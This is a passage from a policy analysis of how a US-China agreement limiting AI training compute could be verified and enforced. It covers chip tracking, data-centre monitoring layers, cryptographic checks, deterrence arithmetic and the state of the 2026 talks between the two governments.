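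The smaller site gives monitors more time but is harder to notice. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. Ten thousand chips need 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory uses.

These figures assume that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability stays the same, but it has been falling quickly as researchers find better training methods. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold in a year. The table shows how long it would then take to train a model as capable as one that originally needed 10^26 operations:

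| Chips | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 days | 480 days | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |

After a year, the run would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit, so the state would not need to hide it. After two years, a site with 1,000 chips could do in under three months what had taken 10,000 chips most of a year. The site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary businesses use.

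### What falling compute needs do to a fixed limit

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. They included some that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations would already not have covered those models.

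In a LessWrong discussion of the figures under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A limit set there might therefore still catch the very strongest models for a while. But backslashN raised a more serious worry about agreements that monitor only large clusters of chips. One proposal would let companies publish their improvements in training methods, on the assumption that only monitored clusters were big enough to exploit them. If the computation needed for training keeps falling, unmonitored clusters will become big enough too.

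The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that since June the company had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25. That proposal was about regulating companies, but a treaty could adopt the same threshold. Monitors would then have more to watch, because 1,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in 290 days, whereas reaching 10^26 in that time takes 10,000. Each further cut would cover more universities and companies that pose little danger, and would make a secret site easier to hide.

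A limit counted in operations also favours the party with more efficient training methods. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is right, the same 10^26 operations would give it a more capable model. A more efficient state would gain the same advantage over its rival without breaking any rule, and the rival might mistake that for cheating. The naval treaties had a milder form of this problem, because two 10,000-ton cruisers were not necessarily equally good ships.

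Negotiators could instead limit "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories hold back at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not capture the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

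The scores come from different test settings, so small gaps mean little, but the general point is sound. If a treaty limits one way of improving a weapon, the parties will work on the others. SALT I capped launchers, and both superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting the chips that companies use for research. Researchers need to run experiments to discover more efficient methods, so this would slow the very process that wears away a training limit. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

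(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same and research compute falls by half, progress slows by about 27 percent, so a sixfold yearly gain becomes roughly 3.7-fold. A 90 percent cut would reduce the gain to about 1.9-fold. If the model is right, even a drastic limit would only delay progress. Labour would probably fall as well, since AI systems that do research also need chips.

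How a company uses its chips would also be difficult to check, because a chip doing an experiment looks much like a chip answering a customer's question. The company would have to reveal how it divides its chips between research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this figure, along with how much research AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee them. It also proposes giving outside evaluators access to internal data. A company that wants to be believed may accept this, but a state hiding a military programme would have little reason to agree.

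Daley accepts that compute is only a temporary measure. Some models now become more capable by spending longer on each answer, which requires no new training run. Daley still defends a compute threshold in the near term, because a large training run gives warning before the model is finished. On this view, the parties would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

### Finding the chips

Under Baker and colleagues' framework, monitors would have to establish that a party has described its declared uses of AI chips accurately and that it has no significant undeclared uses. Undeclared use could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one.

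To rule out hidden data centres, monitors could search for the buildings or track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking the chips. Companies can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so a violator might not need a single conspicuous building. The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow, which makes it easier to count them as they leave the factory than to find them later.

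The count would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example are 0.06 percent of that. Production has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If records missed 1 percent of those shipments, the equivalent of 20,000 H100s would be unaccounted for. Monitors could not tell whether the gap came from a secret stockpile or poor bookkeeping, as with Iraq's missing chemical bombs.

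Millions of chips are also already in use, and nobody tracked them for this purpose when they were sold. Scher and Thiergart suggest beginning with declarations and physical inspections, in which inspectors would count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, so it could start at once, but every participating government would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

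Newer chips could report their own location by answering coded messages from servers around the world, which would time the replies. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply could only make the chip seem farther away. But anyone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity could answer in its place from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips need better protection against this.

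Satellite images and electricity records would help verify large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods. An image can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much cooling it has, but not what its chips are calculating.

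### Checking what known chips are doing

Once monitors know where the chips are, they can try to account for how the chips are used, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The operator declares its workloads, and monitors confirm as many as they can. They then assess whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation.

Small margins of error at each site can add up to a large one for a country. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can account for 95 percent of them, the other 720,000 would allow about 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of a limit of 10^26. But if a state had 20 such sites and could combine their unexplained hours over a year, it would have about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the limit.

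Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually confirm compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | The chip keeps protected records of its work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
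| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use or other physical signs | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for third parties to confirm |

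Network taps and analog sensors have the advantage that engineers could add some versions to chips already in use. Sensors cannot read a program, but they can show that a site used far more power than its declared workloads require. A tap gives much more detail. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, sets out a system built around them:

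1. Taps record the traffic between the chips.
2. The operator commits to the records by handing over a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint does not reveal what is in a record, but no longer matches if somebody alters the record.
3. Monitors pick some of the records at random.
4. Computers in a sealed room, with no connection to the outside, check whether the declared program would really have produced those records.
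5. Only the result of the comparison leaves the room.

Random selection keeps the amount of checking small, as it did under New START. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 for a banned run, making a tenth of its records false. Thirty random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, if the check can recognise it. The difficult part is ensuring that the taps capture everything and that a disguised program does not pass the check.

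Some rules could be verified without access to the program. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can flow into and out of a small group of chips. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data with the rest of the cluster, while chips answering users' questions exchange little more than text with the outside world. Monitors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a low-bandwidth connection beyond the group. The group could then still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would require physical access to the site and modest changes to existing equipment.

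If monitors test a model before release, they also need to know that it is the one the company uses. Some chips can already run a program in a protected area that neither side can look into, and can confirm which model was running there. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a government with large resources. They also think the science of testing is at an early stage, so monitors might confirm that they had the right model and still fail to learn whether it was dangerous.

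### How ready the tools are

People are the cheapest and most readily available source of evidence, since interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new devices. Defectors played a large part in exposing the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and a large AI project employs many people, any of whom might talk. Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state, particularly one that could punish an informer's family. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among its options and cautions that developers' reports about their own systems cannot replace outside checks.

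The technical layers are less ready. Baker and colleagues had a plausible answer to every implementation problem they found, but they expect that a violator could get around the devices on or near chips until research has progressed substantially. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. One promising device, a secure processor attached to each chip that can inspect the chip's memory, might take less than two years to design and test. Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, from August 2026, that work on technical demonstrations was still "in its infant stages" and short of money and skilled people.

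*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is more hopeful, finding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions and without speculative advances in technology. This seems compatible with the other assessments, which also find the work possible and mostly unfinished. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year for three years in the meantime, the total gain would be 216-fold, and the 10,000 chips could do in less than a day and a half what once took them 290 days. The trend may not last, but a monitoring system designed around today's training runs could be out of date by the time it is ready.

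More access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors inside a data centre can often do tasks that devices cannot yet do remotely. But rivals are unlikely to grant that access readily, so the governments that trust each other least have the greatest need for the advanced tools.

Chinese and Western researchers have started to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues group the methods into three complementary approaches, which are broadly oversight (such as audits and interviews), proofs (which cryptography can supply) and infrastructure (such as monitoring devices in data centres). They warn that some methods are more mature than others, and they want both countries to be able to trust the research that develops them. They propose options for discussion and do not speak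 for either government, but their work usefully shows that specialists from both countries can agree on a list of methods.

### Why better monitoring can expose more secrets

To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what program they are running. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A government could reasonably fear that a rival inspecting its sites would use this information in a crisis. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, the limit on how much a state can safely let others see, therefore applies to data centres as well as missile bases.

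Daley's more original claim is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Analysis good enough to detect a banned run from power and network readings can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. Better AI systems may later extract still more from stored readings. A government that expects this will supply less data. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital can use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying, which leads the government to supply even less data.

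Even the modest agreement that Daley imagines, in which a joint secretariat would check declared training runs, depends on the United States and China both valuing early warning. If a government thinks a short lead in AI could become permanent dominance, it has good reason to keep its progress secret, and no monitoring system will change its mind.

The reply to Daley comes mostly from cryptography. Lawfare explains that one state can run an agreed program on its private data, and another can be certain of the result without seeing the data. In the simplest case, the result would be a yes or no on whether a run stayed under the limit. Cankaya's sealed room is meant to achieve much the same by physical means, with cryptographic proofs as an alternative once they are practical. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on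 a narrow set of claims to check and withhold everything else, including the models and customers' data.

If these methods worked well, they would weaken the link between assurance and exposure that the cycle depends on. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that could safely allow only a 0.6 chance of detection might be able to allow 0.8, because the extra monitoring would reveal nothing beyond violations. Daley agrees with this aim and calls it "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm for itself what monitors collected, kept and passed on.

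Even a perfect cryptographic proof about a declared run cannot reveal a run that the state did not declare. To look for one, monitors need chip counts and locations, which are themselves sensitive. Cryptography also protects secrets only if the device running it works as claimed. Chinese officials would have to trust equipment that Americans had examined, and vice versa, and either side might suspect a hidden flaw in a chip that the other had designed. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can vet, but they list matching a finished chip to its published design among the unsolved research problems.

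Governments will also keep spying. They can combine a monitoring system's narrow answers with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific publications and stolen documents, and no treaty can control what they infer. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and would be satisfied with measuring and reducing it.

Daley gives reasons to expect this cycle but no evidence of how strong it would be. Nuclear negotiators faced similar fears and still agreed on monitoring at Votkinsk and warhead counts under New START. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker's earlier study, concludes that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems with AI to a level that nuclear arms control managed. This preparation includes developing methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, and building an incomplete early system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they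 wanted to.

Joint testing before negotiations would be a practical way to find out who is right. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley recommends something similar for AI, but in much shorter cycles, with American and Chinese specialists measuring what a tool detects and what information it leaks.

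### How AI differs from missiles

Daley draws on Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles and biotechnology, and places AI between the two. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian structures. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. An AI training cluster is large like a silo and uses a lot of electricity, but it is as widely useful as a fermenter.

| | Missiles in silos | Biotechnology | Large AI clusters |
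|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Yes | Hardly | The building is, its work is not |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Very little | Very wide | Very wide |
| What a successful programme produces | A large object | A small quantity of germs | A file that anyone can copy |

The civilian uses make strict inspection more disruptive. Inspectors at a missile base could disrupt only military work, but a data centre may be serving hospitals and banks while it trains a model. The company that owns it also has secrets to protect. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are competing to lead in AI, so a government may sign an agreement that it then has to impose on powerful firms.

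These obstacles may favour lighter checks at first. The Alva Myrdal Centre's AMC Insights (2026) argues that AI rules could most feasibly borrow arms control's less intrusive mechanisms, such as monitoring requirements that apply automatically above a certain level. Such checks would be easier to negotiate but would provide less protection against a determined cheat, the main worry when a partner has a bad record.

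The difference in speed may matter most. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar late and could still demand its demolition, but a state with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. Once the model exists, its owners can copy it to other sites, and finding the cluster that trained it would not reveal where the copies are, so monitors would have to detect the violation before the run finished.

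## Terms for an AI agreement with a state that has broken others

The United States and China have no agreement that limits how either trains AI models. Most people who have argued for or against one accept that a party might cheat, but they disagree about whether the others could do anything about it.

### Denying chips instead of negotiating

Dodge and Hochberg call an AI treaty a category error, because arms control works by counting weapons and an AI model is a general-purpose tool. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument.) They also think China favours a treaty because it is behind and rules that slowed only law-abiding countries would help it catch up. They want the United States and its allies to withhold chips,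 chip-making tools, cloud access, software and skilled people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

Their point about inspection applies to how people use a finished model, whereas a compute limit applies to training, which leaves clearer traces. Beijing may also be able to enforce such a limit at home. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, China already reviews AI systems before release to control what they generate, and could easily adapt this review to safety. This shows that China is able to comply, but not that it wants to.

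Denial has the clear advantage of not depending on Beijing to keep a promise. It does depend on controlling where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly that has worked. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from such leaks that nobody could enforce a treaty. The leaks are equally strong evidence against denial, which requires tracking the same chips without any right to look inside a Chinese data centre.

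China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, have earned more in China than at home, and that Beijing has its own export controls. American leverage may not last either, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates of five to ten years. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will have less to withhold and will know less about how many chips China has.

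Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States has to offer mutual limits and back the offer with a credible threat to restrict trade if China refuses.

### Planning for some cheating

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a much stricter agreement, which would halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone can build it safely. Its members have often heard the objection that China would sign and then start a secret project. They propose verification to find such a project and enforcement to stop it, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as destroying data centres.

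Monitors would bring most existing chips under supervision and track new ones from the factory. The agreement would ban research that makes AI more capable or efficient. Auditors would work inside AI companies, much as American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Companies would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations, including its code, and use only approved methods.

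The MIRI post's author guesses that this would leave between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At the speeds assumed earlier, a secret run of 10^26 operations would take most of a year on the lower number of chips and less than six days on the higher, so monitors would have that long to find it.

The ban on research is meant to stop small numbers of hidden chips from becoming more useful over time, but it is the least developed part of the plan. MIRI has no working definition of the research it would ban. It cites early work suggesting that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so limits on chips would not prevent them. Its author also guesses that removing the 500 best researchers would cut progress to about a third of its present rate, and a group that small would be practical to watch individually. That guess assumes people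 still do most of the research, but by September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for slower development partly because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development.

### Restraint without trust

Wagman (2026) responds to Amodei's appeal with a proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doubts that Washington and Beijing will agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of AI research done by AI systems alone, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause if those signs appear.

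An agreement to pause only when warning signs appear is attractive because it requires nothing until there is evidence of danger. But several of the signs are visible only inside a company, so a state that wanted to keep going could hide them, and its partner would not know it was time to pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

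Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is rational for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* they add that governments can constrain its development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether restraint is rational depends on what each side expects to gain by racing alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. These invented payoffs have the same structure:

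| | Other side restrains itself | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain yourself | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best by matching the other. If a government puts the chance that its partner will hold back at q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better only if q is above 2/3. A record of broken commitments can lower q to, say, 0.5, and then both sides race although both would prefer that neither did.

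A state needs less trust in its partner if it can detect violations in time to respond. Suppose a state that catches its partner racing can respond soon enough to get a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4q + 1.5(1 − q), where q is the probability that the partner also shows restraint, and q only has to be above 1/3 for restraint to be the better choice.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, however, racing beats restraint whatever the other side does, and the case for voluntary restraint fails. This is roughly how Dodge and Hochberg see China's position. Lawfare has published the opposite view, that the closer a race is, the more sense a truce makes, because neither side can count on winning. The disagreement is about the size and certainty of the prize, neither of which anyone has measured.

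In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) assumes that the prize for defecting is tremendous and proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gain. Unusually, Manheim expects a future superintelligence to impose the penalty, because a system that shared human ideas of fairness might refuse to reward people who had built it by defecting.

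Under the compliance condition, p > G/(G + L), a loss of 150 against a gain of 100 would reduce the required chance of detection to 0.4. But a government that saw only a one-in-five chance of its own AI turning on it would count that loss as 30, which would bring the requirement back to 0.77. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for agreements would also be dangerous to its makers. That is a good reason for caution, but a government confident enough to cheat may also be confident that its AI will be loyal, and the history of arms control offers no evidence either way.

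### How many checks are enough

Wagman's standard is close to the compliance condition in words, and the condition shows what it would demand. All the numbers here are illustrative. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 30, monitors need a 0.77 chance of timely detection. Suppose they have three independent checks, such as satellite images, network taps and whistleblowers, and each has a 0.4 chance of catching a violation in time. The violation escapes only if all three miss it, so the combined chance of detection is:

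1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.78

Three such checks are barely enough, and two fall short at 0.64. A check that finds the violation after the model is finished adds nothing to this total.

Real checks may share weaknesses. Network taps and random tests of a data centre's records both fail if the violation happens at a site that nobody has declared. If s is the chance that a violator has found a way around every check at once, the chance of detection with n checks is:

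(1 − s) × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

The table shows how many checks each set of assumptions requires.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Detection needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 30 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Stronger penalty | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Weaker penalty | 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Larger prize | 300 | 30 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Very large prize | 1,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Shared weakness of 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 0.77 | 4 |
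| Shared weakness of 0.25 | 100 | 30 | 0.77 | No number is enough |

Tripling the prize has the same effect as cutting the penalty by two-thirds, because only the ratio between them matters. In the last row, a violator has a one-in-four chance of evading every check, so the total chance of detection cannot exceed 0.75, however many checks the monitors add. Another sensor in a declared data centre would therefore help much less than a new way to find undeclared data centres.

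### A government that expects to lose everything

The condition assumes that a state loses nothing by keeping the treaty. A government may instead believe that complying will let its rival win, perhaps because it suspects the rival of cheating. If C is what it expects to lose by complying, deterring it requires:

p > (G + C) / (G + L)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 30, increasing C from 0 to 10 raises the required chance of detection from 0.77 to 0.85. When C reaches 30, the government expects to lose as much by keeping the treaty as by being caught, so even certain detection would not make cheating worse than complying. Iraq was close to this position in August 1990, when it ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb.

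One answer is to raise L. MIRI's threat to destroy data centres would raise it greatly if it were believed, but it is doubtful that China would believe it. No government in the cases described earlier attacked a nuclear-armed state for breaking an arms treaty, and after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into its secret programme.

The other answer is to lower C, mostly by convincing a frightened government that its rival is complying. Inspecting American data centres would therefore help deter Chinese cheating, and vice versa. Terms that do not leave one side permanently behind would also help, which is Salib's point about second place.

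Fear of AI itself has the opposite effect from fear of losing the race. MIRI argues that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks and enforce the rules fiercely. They would also have no reason to cheat, since building superintelligence would bring about the disaster they feared. The greatest danger to the agreement would be a government that did not share this belief and saw that its rivals had paused.

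### Terms that a bad record should change

States negotiating with a partner that has broken past agreements are likely to want more intrusive inspection, and history supports this for limits that require real sacrifice. Inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its medium-range missiles, while its uninspected biological weapons programme continued. But Russia's refusal of inspections in 2022 showed that a state can withdraw access during a crisis. An agreement with such a state therefore needs some checks that work from outside its territory, such as satellite images and records of chip sales. Nobody knows whether monitoring devices inside data centres would stay in operation through a political crisis. The host state could unplug them, although this would at least warn the other parties.

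Splitting a large commitment into stages can lower the gain from any one violation. If each of ten stages offered a gain of 10 and the loss from being caught stayed at 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would be 0.25, so a single check with a 0.4 chance of detecting a violation would be enough at each stage. New START gave both sides seven years to reach its limits, and the monetary data suggest that a period of restraint is a better guide to future compliance than a signature. But a state could keep the easy early promises and cheat at the end. The gains from AI also may not divide evenly across stages, since one hidden training run might deliver most of them.

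Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting even more modestly, with regular exchanges between technical experts. Red lines and limits on releasing models would come only after some trust had gradually returned. Seismologists worked together in a similar way before the nuclear test ban, but their preparation took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

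Brookings also thinks these exchanges should not be a bargain in which each side gives something up for the other. That may suit talks among scientists, but for binding limits, past agreements favour reciprocal steps that each side can reverse if the other stops. Ukraine had only a promise after it handed over its warheads, whereas the United States could respond to Russia's suspension of New START by withholding its own data. In an AI agreement, idling chips would be reversible, but disclosing a training method would not. The steps do not have to be equal. The Soviet Union accepted much larger missile cuts than the United States did, though Japan eventually left the treaties that limited it to a smaller navy.

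Notice before exit worked well in the Japanese case because Britain used the two years to prepare. Russia, by contrast, stopped sending New START data about a week after announcing that it was suspending the treaty. An AI agreement could require six months' notice and keep the limits and monitoring in force until that period ended. If a state took 29 days to train a banned model on 100,000 chips, its partner would have about seven months' warning, or 29 days if the state ignored the notice period. Given the American record of withdrawals, this term would mostly reassure Beijing. The six-month period is borrowed from missile treaties, and no one knows whether it would be right for AI.

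Warning is useful only to a state that can act on it, as Britain could with its new battleships and the United States still could with its reserve warheads. For AI, spare capacity would mean chips, electricity and staff that a complying state kept available for its own training run. But a state could also use 100,000 reserve chips to break out of the agreement, so each side's reserve would look like a threat to the other. A MIRI author discusses a supervised "shadow" project to estimate what a secret one could achieve, but has mixed feelings about it because it might mean doing the dangerous research oneself. A state that started second could catch up in battleships because they took years to build, but it is unclear whether it could do so in AI.

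The most common failure in the record is that governments detected a violation and then did little. Penalties agreed in advance address this. The best evidence, though ambiguous, comes from the oil tanker treaty, which let ports detain a ship without waiting for a diplomatic decision. An automatic penalty can avoid a veto, but somebody still has to trigger it. The 2015 Iran deal let any party bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, about six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

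Withholding chips would be the natural penalty for violating an AI agreement, but the United States already withholds many of them from China, so it has less left to take away. Denying China all chips now would weaken deterrence later by reducing what China could lose from a violation, unless Washington is willing to relax some controls in return for an agreement and restore them after a violation. Whether it could restore them quickly enough is conjecture, and chips already delivered would stay in China.

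### Where the US-Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate terms like these. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) say such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

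*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they restrict nothing and include no verification or enforcement. They could still keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but that would require details that were missing in mid-November. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the next round to cover checks on advanced models before release, though China's public summary did not mention such checks. The round was due in November, but neither side had announced a date by the 17th.

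Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry had said in September that it wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, so the two governments also disagree about where any rules should be made.

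On 20 November Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". The official Chinese account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention a military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Like other limits on military AI, the pledge would be very hard to check, and it probably rules out little that either military was planning to do.

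Washington is carrying out much of the policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the fragile détente between the two countries. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military pledge. Trump and Xi, who still have a tariff deal to finish, are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
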